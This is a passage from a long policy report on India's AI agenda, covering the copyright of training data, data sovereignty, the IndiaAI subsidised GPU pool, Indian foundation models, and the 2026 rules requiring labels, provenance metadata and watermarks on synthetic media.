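It also has an unusual security exception. According to Trade Notes, either government may take any action it considers necessary to protect essential security interests, including communications infrastructure, unless the action is a disguised restriction on trade. India could cite this clause to block a transfer of sensitive data, but an order that mainly helped Indian AI companies would be hard to defend under it.

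### Payment for work used in training

Copyright gives creators a firmer claim over their work than data protection law gives people over their data, since a copyright owner can normally refuse permission. The government's proposal for AI training would replace that power with a right to payment. The commerce ministry's industry department, the DPIIT, published the proposal on 8 December 2025 in a working paper by an eight-member committee. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully but would owe royalties fixed under the law, as LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reported. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

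The committee presented this as a middle course. It rejected both free use for text and data mining and the voluntary licences that creators preferred. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) describes free use as the technology companies' preference. One licence for everything would spare a small Indian developer from negotiating with thousands of publishers, but a novelist who objected to AI could not withhold her books.

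In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took a position more favourable to developers. ANI, the news agency that interviewed Modi in February, had sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked the court to stop it from using ANI's articles while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused. Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* reports that the judge held that storing the articles for training was fair dealing under section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which covers private or personal use, including research. He observed that OpenAI used the scraped material privately and did not give the public access to it. He also found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles and that ANI had not shown the model reproducing them from memory.

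The judge's reasons included India's ambitions in AI. He wrote that an injunction would harm "the LLMs being developed in India" (the large language models behind chatbots), and that needing licences from many sources would make such models "economically unviable". An Indian company had generated the data and an American one had used it, yet the national interest in building AI counted against the Indian company. The committee designed its single licence to avoid the problem of needing many licences, which weakens the judge's argument about cost.

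The ruling is provisional, and Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, notes that it leaves open whether developers will ever need licences. ANI has appealed, arguing that the exception for private use cannot cover commercial exploitation on this scale, and two judges listed the appeal for hearing on 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The royalty scheme has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). If the July reasoning survives the appeal, developers will have little reason to pay royalties unless Parliament changes the law.

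### A farmer's voice

Suppose a farmer in Maharashtra asks a free crop-advice app, in Marathi, why the leaves of his cotton are turning yellow. The Indian company that runs the app keeps the recording and sells it to an American company, which uses it to train a speech model. The farmer, the state and an Indian developer might each say that the data is theirs, but their legal claims are as follows:

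| Claimant | In December 2026 | From May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer | Very little, unless the app broke its own terms or was careless with sensitive data | Can object that he never consented to the sale, ask for deletion and complain to the Board |
| The Indian state | No ownership, and no general power under the 2023 act to stop the transfer | Can restrict such transfers in future |
| An Indian developer | No claim, but it can try to buy the recording too | The same, with a duty to obtain the farmer's consent |

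In theory, the farmer has a good case from May 2027, because consent to receive crop advice is not consent to the sale of his voice. The act would also cover the American company if its processing were connected with offering products or services to people in India. But deleting the recording would not undo the training, which has already slightly adjusted millions of the speech model's weights in response to his voice. The act does not specify whether a company must retrain a model after a deletion request, and a company would resist doing so for one farmer.

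Copyright would probably not help him either. Under Indian law, the author of a sound recording is its producer, the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making it, and here that is likely to be the app company. If the committee's royalty scheme became law, the payment for the farmer's voice could go to the company that sold it. He would have a better claim if he had sung a song, because the law gives performers their own rights.

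The Indian developer's position is the hardest to reconcile with a reading of MANAV as a promise of national capacity. Neither the data protection act nor the copyright proposal gives an Indian company priority over a foreign one. Both could train on the same material on the same terms, and the richer company could buy more of it. Community rights over data might have changed this by allowing Marathi speakers, or a body acting for them, to set conditions on collections of their speech.

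Some groups are trying to get a similar result through contracts. Kapoor mentions licences that Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, is considering, as well as Mozilla's data collective, where contributors can state how others may use their data. She also favours data cooperatives, which could bargain for many farmers at once. These arrangements do not have to wait for May 2027, but they bind only those who sign them and would not have stopped a company that already had the recording.

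### The "trusted global data framework"

At the plenary, Modi suggested a "trusted global data framework", which is relevant to how data might cross borders. He justified it with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", arguing that nobody can trust AI's output if the data is not "secure, balanced, and reliable", according to PMIndia's summary. The summary has no further detail on what the framework would contain or who would run it.

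A framework would need at least a record of where each dataset came from and what its contributors agreed to, a shared test of quality, conditions for moving data between countries, and someone to check that developers comply. The farmer's recording could then carry a label limiting it to crop advice, which developers in both Pune and California would have to follow. The label would have little effect in California unless American law or a binding agreement required developers there to comply.

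A framework of this kind could allow strong national control over data if control meant the right to set conditions that other countries recognise. A general duty to keep data at home would be much harder to fit into it. Modi asked for balanced data, and a model trained on the world's languages can be balanced only if speakers of those languages share recordings. His call for open, shared code in the inaugural speech and his praise for data-sharing during the Covid pandemic also fit better with a right to set conditions.

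Developers can avoid part of the conflict by sending the model to the data. In federated learning, each hospital or company trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. The raw data stays where it is, but the value extracted from it still leaves the country, and the changes can sometimes reveal details of the data.

A panel at the summit reached a similar compromise under the phrase "sovereign yet connected". Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Data Sovereignty India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the speakers considered complete isolation neither realistic nor desirable. One of them, Sunil Gupta, argued that countries should keep control of critical computing power and storage within their borders. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a proper legal order can require an American cloud company to hand over data it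 controls, even if the servers are in Mumbai.

India has been wary of similar frameworks before. In 2019 Japan promoted "data free flow with trust" at the G20 summit in Osaka, and India declined to sign the accompanying declaration on the digital economy. Modi's proposal also uses the language of trust but puts sovereignty first. Without a text, it is impossible to tell how much his position has changed since 2019.

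### The case for data sovereignty and the case against

The best argument for data sovereignty is about bargaining power. Once a company has copied a dataset and trained on it, it has little reason to negotiate. A single farmer cannot negotiate before that happens, but a state or a cooperative can. Kapoor adds that AI profits go mainly to those who own the infrastructure and hardly at all to the workers who label the data, so access to a finished chatbot is poor compensation. Gurumurthy and Chami want a binding international framework that would treat training data as a commons, a shared resource that nobody may monopolise. They admit that nobody knows how governments would arrive at such a framework.

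India's bargaining power, however, depends on the kind of data. Developers have already collected much of the public web, so withholding more English text would achieve little. Good recordings of rural speech in India's less documented languages are scarcer, so control over them might give India some leverage. But AI works worst in these languages, as Modi has complained, and a government that held back recordings to get a better price would prolong the problem.

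State control of data also does not protect people from the state. The exemptions in the 2023 act are broad enough to cover police databases, and the Delhi police can reach a server in Delhi more easily than one in Dublin. Someone who cares about the personal meaning of Modi's phrase might reasonably prefer strong individual rights, even if data can leave India, to weak rights with data kept in the country.

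Finally, India earns a great deal from processing other countries' data. Its outsourcing companies handle payrolls, medical bills and customer calls for clients around the world, and the 2023 act exempts them from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client. If other governments decided that data belongs to those who generate it and must stay in their countries, these companies would be among the first to lose work.

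## Accessible AI and the invitation to "Design and Develop in India"

The fourth MANAV principle, Accessible and Inclusive, provides the means to act on the slogan that ended Modi's inaugural speech. If AI is a "multiplier" and not a monopoly, small Indian companies can get the chips and data they need to "Design and Develop in India" and then "Deliver to the World". By early December 2026, India had a largely idle pool of subsidised chips, a growing collection of datasets and several models of its own, but American chatbots had hundreds of millions of Indian users.

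### Does success in India travel?

Modi argues for the slogan by presenting India's diversity as a hard test that a model must pass before it can work anywhere. In the ANI interview, he predicted that Indian models would serve "billions in their native languages", according to PMIndia.

Some of what a developer learns in India would be useful abroad. A voice assistant built for India may have to work over noisy phone lines, handle speakers who switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence, and be affordable for customers who can pay very little. Similar problems arise in Nigeria and Indonesia. Knowledge of the languages themselves is less useful elsewhere, since a model trained on Marathi speech would still need Yoruba data to understand Yoruba.

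Someone could test the claim by trying a model built for India on users in Kenya or Brazil, without further training, and comparing it with models designed elsewhere. Paying customers abroad would also be good evidence. The claim would look weaker if an Indian model cost as much to adapt to a new country as any other, or if models designed elsewhere did well in India without going through Modi's test first.

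The last of these has partly happened. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Google's Gemini 229 million and Anthropic's Claude 72 million. By Modi's reasoning these products can go anywhere, but they had already spread almost everywhere without having to be designed in India. User numbers don't measure how well the products work in Telugu, so his complaint about how AI serves speakers of regional languages may still be right. But the numbers give companies little reason to move their design work to India.

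### Who may use the public chips, and at what price

Most of the chips the government offers belong to private cloud companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, which bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price. The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the bill for users it approves. Students, researchers, startups, smaller businesses and government bodies may apply, according to the IndiaAI portal. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, adds that startups need official recognition and experience in AI. Foreign companies, which Modi also invited to build in India, have no separate category.

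Officials advertise a price of about ₹65 (roughly $0.70) per GPU-hour, which Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, describes as considerably below international rates. What a user pays depends heavily on the chip:

| Chip | Lowest bid, per hour | Cost to the user after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹57 | ₹34 |
| Nvidia H100 | about ₹140 | about ₹84 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 |
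| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |
| Average after three rounds of bidding | about ₹115 | about ₹69 |

The bids come from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), except the B200's, which comes from veda.ng, a site that has compared the Mission's publicity with its parliamentary records. The 40 percent rate comes from a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The advertised ₹65 is close to the average after subsidy, although in veda.ng's view it describes the cheaper chips on monthly terms. Either way, a team training a large model will pay more than ₹65.

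One large deal supports this. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, was reportedly billed ₹2.47 billion for using 4,096 H100s over six months, or about ₹138 per GPU-hour. The reported subsidy was ₹987 million, or 40 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, in which an unnamed person familiar with the scheme said that builders of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) get all their computing free. The government may also convert Sarvam's subsidy into a 1 to 2 percent stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

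Experts disagree about whether the Mission should spread its chips widely. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should concentrate them on "a few deserving players", because the advantages of scale compound in the most advanced models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would give researchers in multilingual AI and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and let startups earn larger allocations by showing results. Subbarao's plan fits the word "multiplier" better. Balaji's would probably produce a stronger Indian model, but the public would be paying to create the kind of dominant company that Modi warned against.

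Government entities have been the most frequent users so far. They accounted for 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, and startups and small businesses accounted for 46, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

### The 38,000 chips and the missing 24,000

The 24,000 extra GPUs that Modi promised at the leaders' plenary were due by about 19 August. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that the existing pool had 38,231 GPUs in March.

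A senior IT ministry official was already citing "around 62,000" that month, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*. This is the sum of Modi's two figures, so the official seems to have counted the promised chips as already delivered. In July, the IT minister was still describing the expansion as a future step, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). On 10 August, nine days before the deadline, IANS's *India advances to Global AI power status with innovative governance model* (2026) gave the total as "over 38,000". In October, officials told Business Standard that the latest round of bidding was for 10,000 GPUs. It therefore looks as though the government missed its target and this round would supply less than half of what Modi had promised.

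Even the first figure needs care, because the government counts a chip as "onboarded" once a company has agreed to supply it at the approved price. In June 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. A year later, the suppliers Jio and CtrlS were still having installation delays (Outlook Respawn, 2026).

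India's whole public pool of 38,231 chips needs about a twentieth as much electrical power as one of the largest AI data centres of 2026, which need roughly a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) each. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server around it. If every chip in the pool were an H100, the pool would need about 50 megawatts, but some are smaller, so the true figure is lower. Adding 24,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would bring the pool to about a tenth of a gigawatt. The pool is also spread across the data centres of some fifteen companies, so nobody could use all of it to train one model.

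Most of the pool was idle early in the year, however, so its size has not been the main constraint. The Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use in February. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, gave a lower figure from a letter IndiaAI sent to its suppliers. The suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of the total. The Takshashila figure may include chips that were assigned but not switched on. In October a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

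By August the Mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool could supply that many in ten days. The total probably leaves out foundation-model builders, since Sarvam's reported six months on 4,096 chips would alone come to almost 18 million hours. The full pool could supply even Sarvam's share in less than three weeks.

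In the same month that the official complained of low demand, Indian companies complained that they could not get chips. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reports waits of three to four months, during which an engineering team may have nothing to run. The complaints can both be true, because a company that serves customers all day needs chips it can count on for years, and consultant Abhijeet Kate told Singh that the public scheme caps some leases at seven days. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow deployment, slow allocation and users who cannot afford their share of the cost. Subbarao adds that much of the hardware is better suited to running models than to training them. That explanation seems less persuasive for the first round of bidding,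 in which about three quarters of the chips were H100s or H200s, which can train large models.

In response, the ministry will use the latest round to buy five years of time on each GPU in advance and allocate it as people apply, according to Business Standard. This moves the cost of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. The newspaper also reports that the ministry is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial rates. Those sales would "Deliver to the World" in a limited sense, since India would be exporting time on American-designed chips.

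### AIKosh and the supply of data

AIKosh, the Mission's dataset platform, is the other half of the public supply. According to PIB, the Press Information Bureau, it held 7,500 datasets across 20 sectors in February 2026. That was more than double the July 2025 total, which veda.ng puts at just over 3,000. By December 2025 the platform had 11,000 registered users, who had made 26,000 downloads. That is between three and four downloads per dataset, which suggests that a few are popular and that people have barely used the rest.

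The number of datasets is also a poor measure of their value, because one may hold thousands of hours of transcribed speech and another a single spreadsheet. Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions* lists dataset scores and permission-based access among the platform's features, which would both help a careful developer. But veda.ng notes that the ministry has published no method for removing personal details from the datasets it describes as ready for AI.

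AIKosh has been allotted about ₹2 billion, 2 percent of the Mission's budget, and computing over 40 percent. The physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that these priorities should be reversed, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will record India's languages. Subbarao made the same point to Singh: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus".

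The queue for chips in October is a problem for half of Sahdev's argument. The founder of a robotics company told Business Standard that industrial chip prices sometimes change by a factor of two or three, and a startup cannot wait a decade to benefit from the long-term trend. The other half of the argument is stronger. India could double AIKosh's budget for less than the cost of renting 4,096 H100s for six months at the price reported for Sarvam, and the recordings would still be useful after the chips had been scrapped.

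### The three models launched at the summit

Modi told the summit that three Indian companies, which he did not name, had launched AI models and apps there. Madgula (2026), in *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models*, identifies them as Sarvam, Gnani.ai and BharatGen. BharatGen is a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, so "companies" was imprecise.

- **Sarvam** released two language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, or weights. Both have an open-source licence. The company's products cover 22 Indian languages.
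- **BharatGen** released Param2, a multilingual model with 17 billion parameters.
- **Gnani.ai** released a speech-to-speech model, which takes in a spoken question and answers aloud. This matters in a country where many people cannot read comfortably or would rather not type.

None of these models is large by current standards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model with about a trillion parameters in 2025, and Sarvam is now building one with more than a trillion. A smaller model can still be the better choice for a narrow task because it costs less to run. Modi offered no test results for any of the models he cited. Testing his argument would require people not employed by the developer to compare each model with ChatGPT or Gemini on ordinary requests in languages such as Odia or Assamese.

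Sarvam has better evidence of use than the other two. According to Dhruvaraj, the company told developers in July that its service handled more than two million conversations a day and that its speech models transcribed over 500,000 hours of audio a month. Its technology runs voice services for Aadhaar in ten languages, and SBI Life, a large insurer, is introducing Sarvam's conversational agent for 80 million customers. These are uses of Indian AI by people whom English-language products serve badly, but they are mostly sales to institutions in India and do not show that the models can succeed abroad.

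The sums are also still small. Sarvam's revenue rose thirtyfold to ₹451 million in the year to March 2026, but Indians spent about ₹1.13 billion on ChatGPT in the next three months alone.

The government has since expanded its support to twenty foundation model proposals, twelve for large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight for small language models.

### Tax relief and investment pledges

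The main inducement for foreign companies is a tax break. In the interview, Modi said only that the 2026–27 budget expanded support for data centres and cloud infrastructure. The budget, presented two weeks earlier, offered foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services they sell worldwide from data centres in India, provided they serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. A related Indian company that owns the data centre can declare a profit of 15 percent on its costs and avoid a dispute with the tax authorities over what it should have charged.

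This relief depends on where the servers are. A company could design its model in California, train it in Texas and still qualify by delivering its service to the world from a data centre in Visakhapatnam. The measure should attract buildings, power lines and some skilled jobs, but it does little to encourage companies to design and develop in India, the first half of Modi's slogan.

The summit also produced infrastructure pledges that Vaishnaw said exceeded $250 billion. The two largest came from the Indian groups Reliance, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. Amazon and Microsoft had announced their own plans, worth tens of billions of dollars, two months before the summit. Pledges like these are not binding, and companies may cut them if demand disappoints or electricity runs short. It would be unreasonable to expect companies to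 have spent much of the money within ten months, or to count the pledges as investment already made.

The government's own spending has lagged far behind the announcements. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in March 2024. By 9 February 2026, a week before the summit, the agency that runs the Mission had received ₹4 billion of it, or 3.9 percent, according to the parliamentary reply that veda.ng analyses. TICE News' *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government budgeted ₹20 billion for the Mission in 2025–26, then cut that to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for 2026–27.

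The Mission has awarded more in subsidies than it had received in cash. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the total awarded at about ₹13.3 billion. The Mission presumably pays suppliers as users consume their hours, so it also underspends its budget when the pool is underused.

### The case for open code

Modi wants AI to be a "Global Common Good". He argues that many people can make shared code safer. This argument comes from ordinary software, where anyone who can read a program may find its faults. It applies less directly to AI, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers that a person cannot read the way an engineer reads code.

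With open weights, outsiders can test a model on their own machines without the company's permission, which provides most of what Modi's "glass box" would need. Openness also suits India's industry, since most Indian startups adapt existing models rather than train their own. Kate estimates that about 60 percent of demand for the public chips comes from startups that want to run chatbots and similar services.

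A company cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with modest skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards, including those against the deepfakes that Modi wants to ban. Openness lets more people repair a model, but it also lets more people misuse it. Modi's claim that openness makes AI safer is therefore fairly convincing for a crop-advice assistant and much less so for a system that can find weaknesses in a bank's software.

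India follows Modi's advice only in part. Sarvam's two models are open, and AIKosh shares hundreds more. But the twenty government-supported teams keep the intellectual property in their models, so they decide whether to publish them. If the government believed strongly in open code, it could have made it a condition of the subsidy. In its trade deal with Britain, India also agreed not to force software owners to hand over source code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which India is courting, all keep the weights of their best models secret, while Chinese companies come closest to Modi's ideal.

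### Foreign chips and foreign models

This last fact caused a dispute in November 2026. On the 17th, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned against dependence on foreign technology in a speech reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same week, Sarvam opened Token Factory, which sells access to its own model and to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) describes the anger online, which was sharper because Sarvam had been one of the first startups to get subsidised chips. Sarvam said it was already handling over 450 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day on one DeepSeek model.

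The founders replied that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the new service, and that the revenue would help pay for Indian models. Raghavan also argued that running a foreign model on Indian servers keeps users' data in the country. Otherwise, he said, Indians would give up their data as well as their money to use AI. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied Sarvam had misused public support, which was for building Indian models and was separate from the company's commercial services.

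Both replies have some merit, but demand for DeepSeek remains awkward for the policy. Sarvam's customers could choose an Indian model on the same platform, and a great many chose a Chinese one. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the government more than the company. They argue that India has picked a few firms to support without building the wider industry those firms need to prosper, and that it should judge its success by the depth of that industry.

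The broader objection is that India provides the land, power and customers while others own the technology. The government answers that sharing matters more than ownership. PIB contrasts India's common pool with countries where a few corporations control advanced computing and so decide who may innovate. Sharing would be a good answer to monopoly inside India if more people used the pool. It does not address sovereignty in the sense of national capacity, because India can neither design nor make the pool's chips. Prasada, the junior IT minister, acknowledged in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country".

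Dependence varies in degree, though. An Indian company that uses ChatGPT can lose access overnight if OpenAI or the American government cuts it off. *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized* (Jacob, 2026) reported that the United States restricted foreign nationals' use of some advanced models in 2026, which made this possibility less remote. A company that runs DeepSeek on a server in Bengaluru can keep its copy whatever Beijing does, although it may not get the next version. A company that uses Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model could count on Indian engineers to improve it. All three companies would still be using foreign chips, but installed chips keep working if a supplier stops selling new ones.

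India is trying to close this last gap too. By August 2026 the government had approved twelve semiconductor projects with committed investment of ₹1.64 trillion, and three had begun commercial production. These projects are unlikely to replace Nvidia soon. The largest early one, Tata's plant at Dholera in Gujarat, is meant to make chips at 28 nanometres and above, which suit cars and appliances, while Nvidia's H100 is made with a far finer, 4-nanometre-class process. Sarvam has about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000, and it raised $75 million from Nvidia in its latest funding round.

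## Valid and legitimate AI: labelling machine-made content

The fifth MANAV principle is that AI must be "lawful and verifiable", and Modi's request for authenticity labels is its most concrete form. On 10 February 2026, nine days before his speech, India's IT ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries to require labels on realistic synthetic images, sound and video. The Press Information Bureau cites the amendment in support of the principle, but the two are only loosely related, because a label shows that software made a video, not whether the software is accurate, fair or safe.

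The amendment's labelling rules do not cover text and specify no technical standard. The amendment's largest measured effect so far comes from provisions that apply to all content, AI-made or not. These now require platforms to remove unlawful material much faster and to block copies automatically. Several people are challenging this system in court.

Nutrition labels are easier to enforce than the content labels Modi compared them with. An inspector can trace a packet of biscuits to a factory, test what is in it and fine the manufacturer. Someone who fakes a video of a politician is usually anonymous and has a strong incentive to remove the label. Labels therefore work best on content from people willing to be honest, and the available techniques differ mainly in how hard they are for others to evade.

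### Visible labels

A visible label is a line of text, an icon or a spoken notice showing that AI made the content. The AI tool can add the label when it creates the file, or a platform can add it later if the uploader declares the content synthetic or software detects signs of AI. The label's main advantage over the other techniques is that people can read or hear it without special equipment.

Visible labels are the easiest to remove, because people can crop them out, blur them or cover them with a sticker. OpenAI put a moving visible mark on videos from its Sora 2 app in the autumn of 2025, and websites that erased the mark appeared within days. Platforms also label content unreliably. Journalists at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted about 500 AI-made images and videos on large platforms in 2025 and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 percent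 of them. Patchy labelling can mislead viewers, because those who get used to labels may assume that anything without one is real.

### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels inside the file. The most widely used format comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, and works in three stages:

1. **Signing.** The camera or AI tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It writes a record with the hash, the name of the tool and a statement such as "made with AI", then signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key.
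2. **Editing.** If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the format, the program adds the crop to the history, calculates a new hash and signs again.
3. **Checking.** A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates. If someone has changed the file without recording the change, the hashes do not match.

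The signature's cryptography is very hard to break, but a picture can lose its signed record without anyone breaking it. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. Most genuine photographs have no signed record either, so a missing record does not show whether a picture is machine-made.

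A valid signature can also mislead, because it proves who signed a statement, not that the statement is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras' authenticity service after a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of metadata. To watermark a picture, the AI tool changes the brightness or colour of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the key measures how closely the picture matches the pattern. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, part of it usually survives compression or a modest crop.

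Text has no pixels to adjust, but a language model makes a choice at every token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the best-known way of hiding a signal in those choices in 2023. Before each token, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a marked list and an unmarked one. It then makes the marked tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists for any text and count how many of its tokens were marked. It then calculates

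z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share that would fall on the marked list by chance, and s is the number that the detector found there. The top line is the surplus of marked tokens over the expected number, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5, chance would put about 100 tokens on the marked list. If the detector finds 130, the surplus is 30, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, and z is about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score this high less than once in 50,000 times. A platform that used this score as its threshold and checked a million human-written posts of this length every day would still wrongly flag about a dozen of them.

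Text watermarks are less reliable in short passages. By the same formula, a 20-token message with the same proportion of marked tokens has 13 of them and a z of only 1.3, which ordinary text reaches about one time in eight. Rewording also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the number of marked tokens falls to about 115 and z to 2.1, which is far too weak for an accusation. A watermark is also hard to hide in a legal quotation or a line of standard code, where the model has little freedom to choose its words.

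Image watermarks are sturdier, but they can still be removed. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks without needing details of how the scheme works or access to its detector. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme they tested to 43 percent. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can simply switch the watermark off.

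A Microsoft study published in February 2026 concluded that no single technique was enough and that a signed record linked to a watermark gave the most reliable results. It also warned that someone could discredit a real picture by adding signs of AI to it. For example, a politician could do this to footage of themselves taking a bribe.

### What India's rules cover

The amendment defines "synthetically generated information" as audio, images or video that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". The content must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) reproduces the clause. The definition does not require the use of AI, so a skilful fake made with ordinary editing software also counts. A realistic AI picture of an empty kitchen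 in a flat for rent seems to fall outside the definition, because it shows neither a person nor an event.

The rules also exempt routine good-faith editing, ordinary documents that are not false, and changes that improve accessibility or quality, such as subtitles. The definition does not cover text on its own, as the law firm Khaitan & Co notes in Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. In his speech, Modi gave the growing volume of AI-made "text, images, and videos" as the reason for watermarks and source standards, so India's rules cover only part of what he described.

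Some synthetic content is banned outright, and intermediaries must use technical measures to prevent it:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and obscene content or content that invades privacy;
- false documents and electronic records;
- content that helps people make or obtain explosives, arms or ammunition;
- depictions of a person or event that misrepresent what someone said or did, or what happened, in a way that is likely to deceive.

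Other machine-made content is legal if it has a label. The label must be easy to notice, and audio must begin with a spoken notice. The file must also contain permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with an identifier for the tool that made it, "to the extent technically feasible", according to the law firm JSA (2026). Modi told ANI that India had notified "rules requiring watermarking of AI-generated content", according to PMIndia. The rules do not require a watermark, though using one would be one way to comply.

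An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10 percent of a picture. The ministry dropped this rule, and Nanda approved of the change, but a later draft amendment would require a label to stay on screen throughout a video. In its comments on that amendment, SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, doubts that permanent labels are possible, because people can remove watermarks and bypass metadata.

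### Who must do what, and how fast

Tools that make synthetic content have different duties from platforms that spread it. A tool must warn its users about the penalties for misuse, block the banned categories, and add the label and metadata to everything else. It must not offer a button that removes them. These duties apply only if the tool counts as an intermediary, and whether chatbots do is unsettled. Nanda also sees a problem with the screening duties. Under Indian law, an intermediary's immunity depends on its passive role in receiving, storing or transmitting other people's material, so a business that must judge that material may no longer qualify. Under the amendment, a business does not lose its immunity by removing content, but Nanda questions whether rules can override the act they were made under.

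Large social media platforms must ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label any synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content breaches its legal duty of care. The rule depends on effective detection tools, which have little to detect when a fraudster answers "no" and uploads a file without metadata.

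The amendment also shortened several deadlines, which the ministry lists in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
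| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, points out that these deadlines apply to all content. It also objects that the government consulted mainly on synthetic content and then added substantial duties that were not in its draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation made a similar complaint about the list of banned content, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*.

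A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, the legal immunity for what its users post, though the rules set no fine. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, losing that immunity is a far greater threat than a fine, so it has a strong reason to remove anything doubtful.

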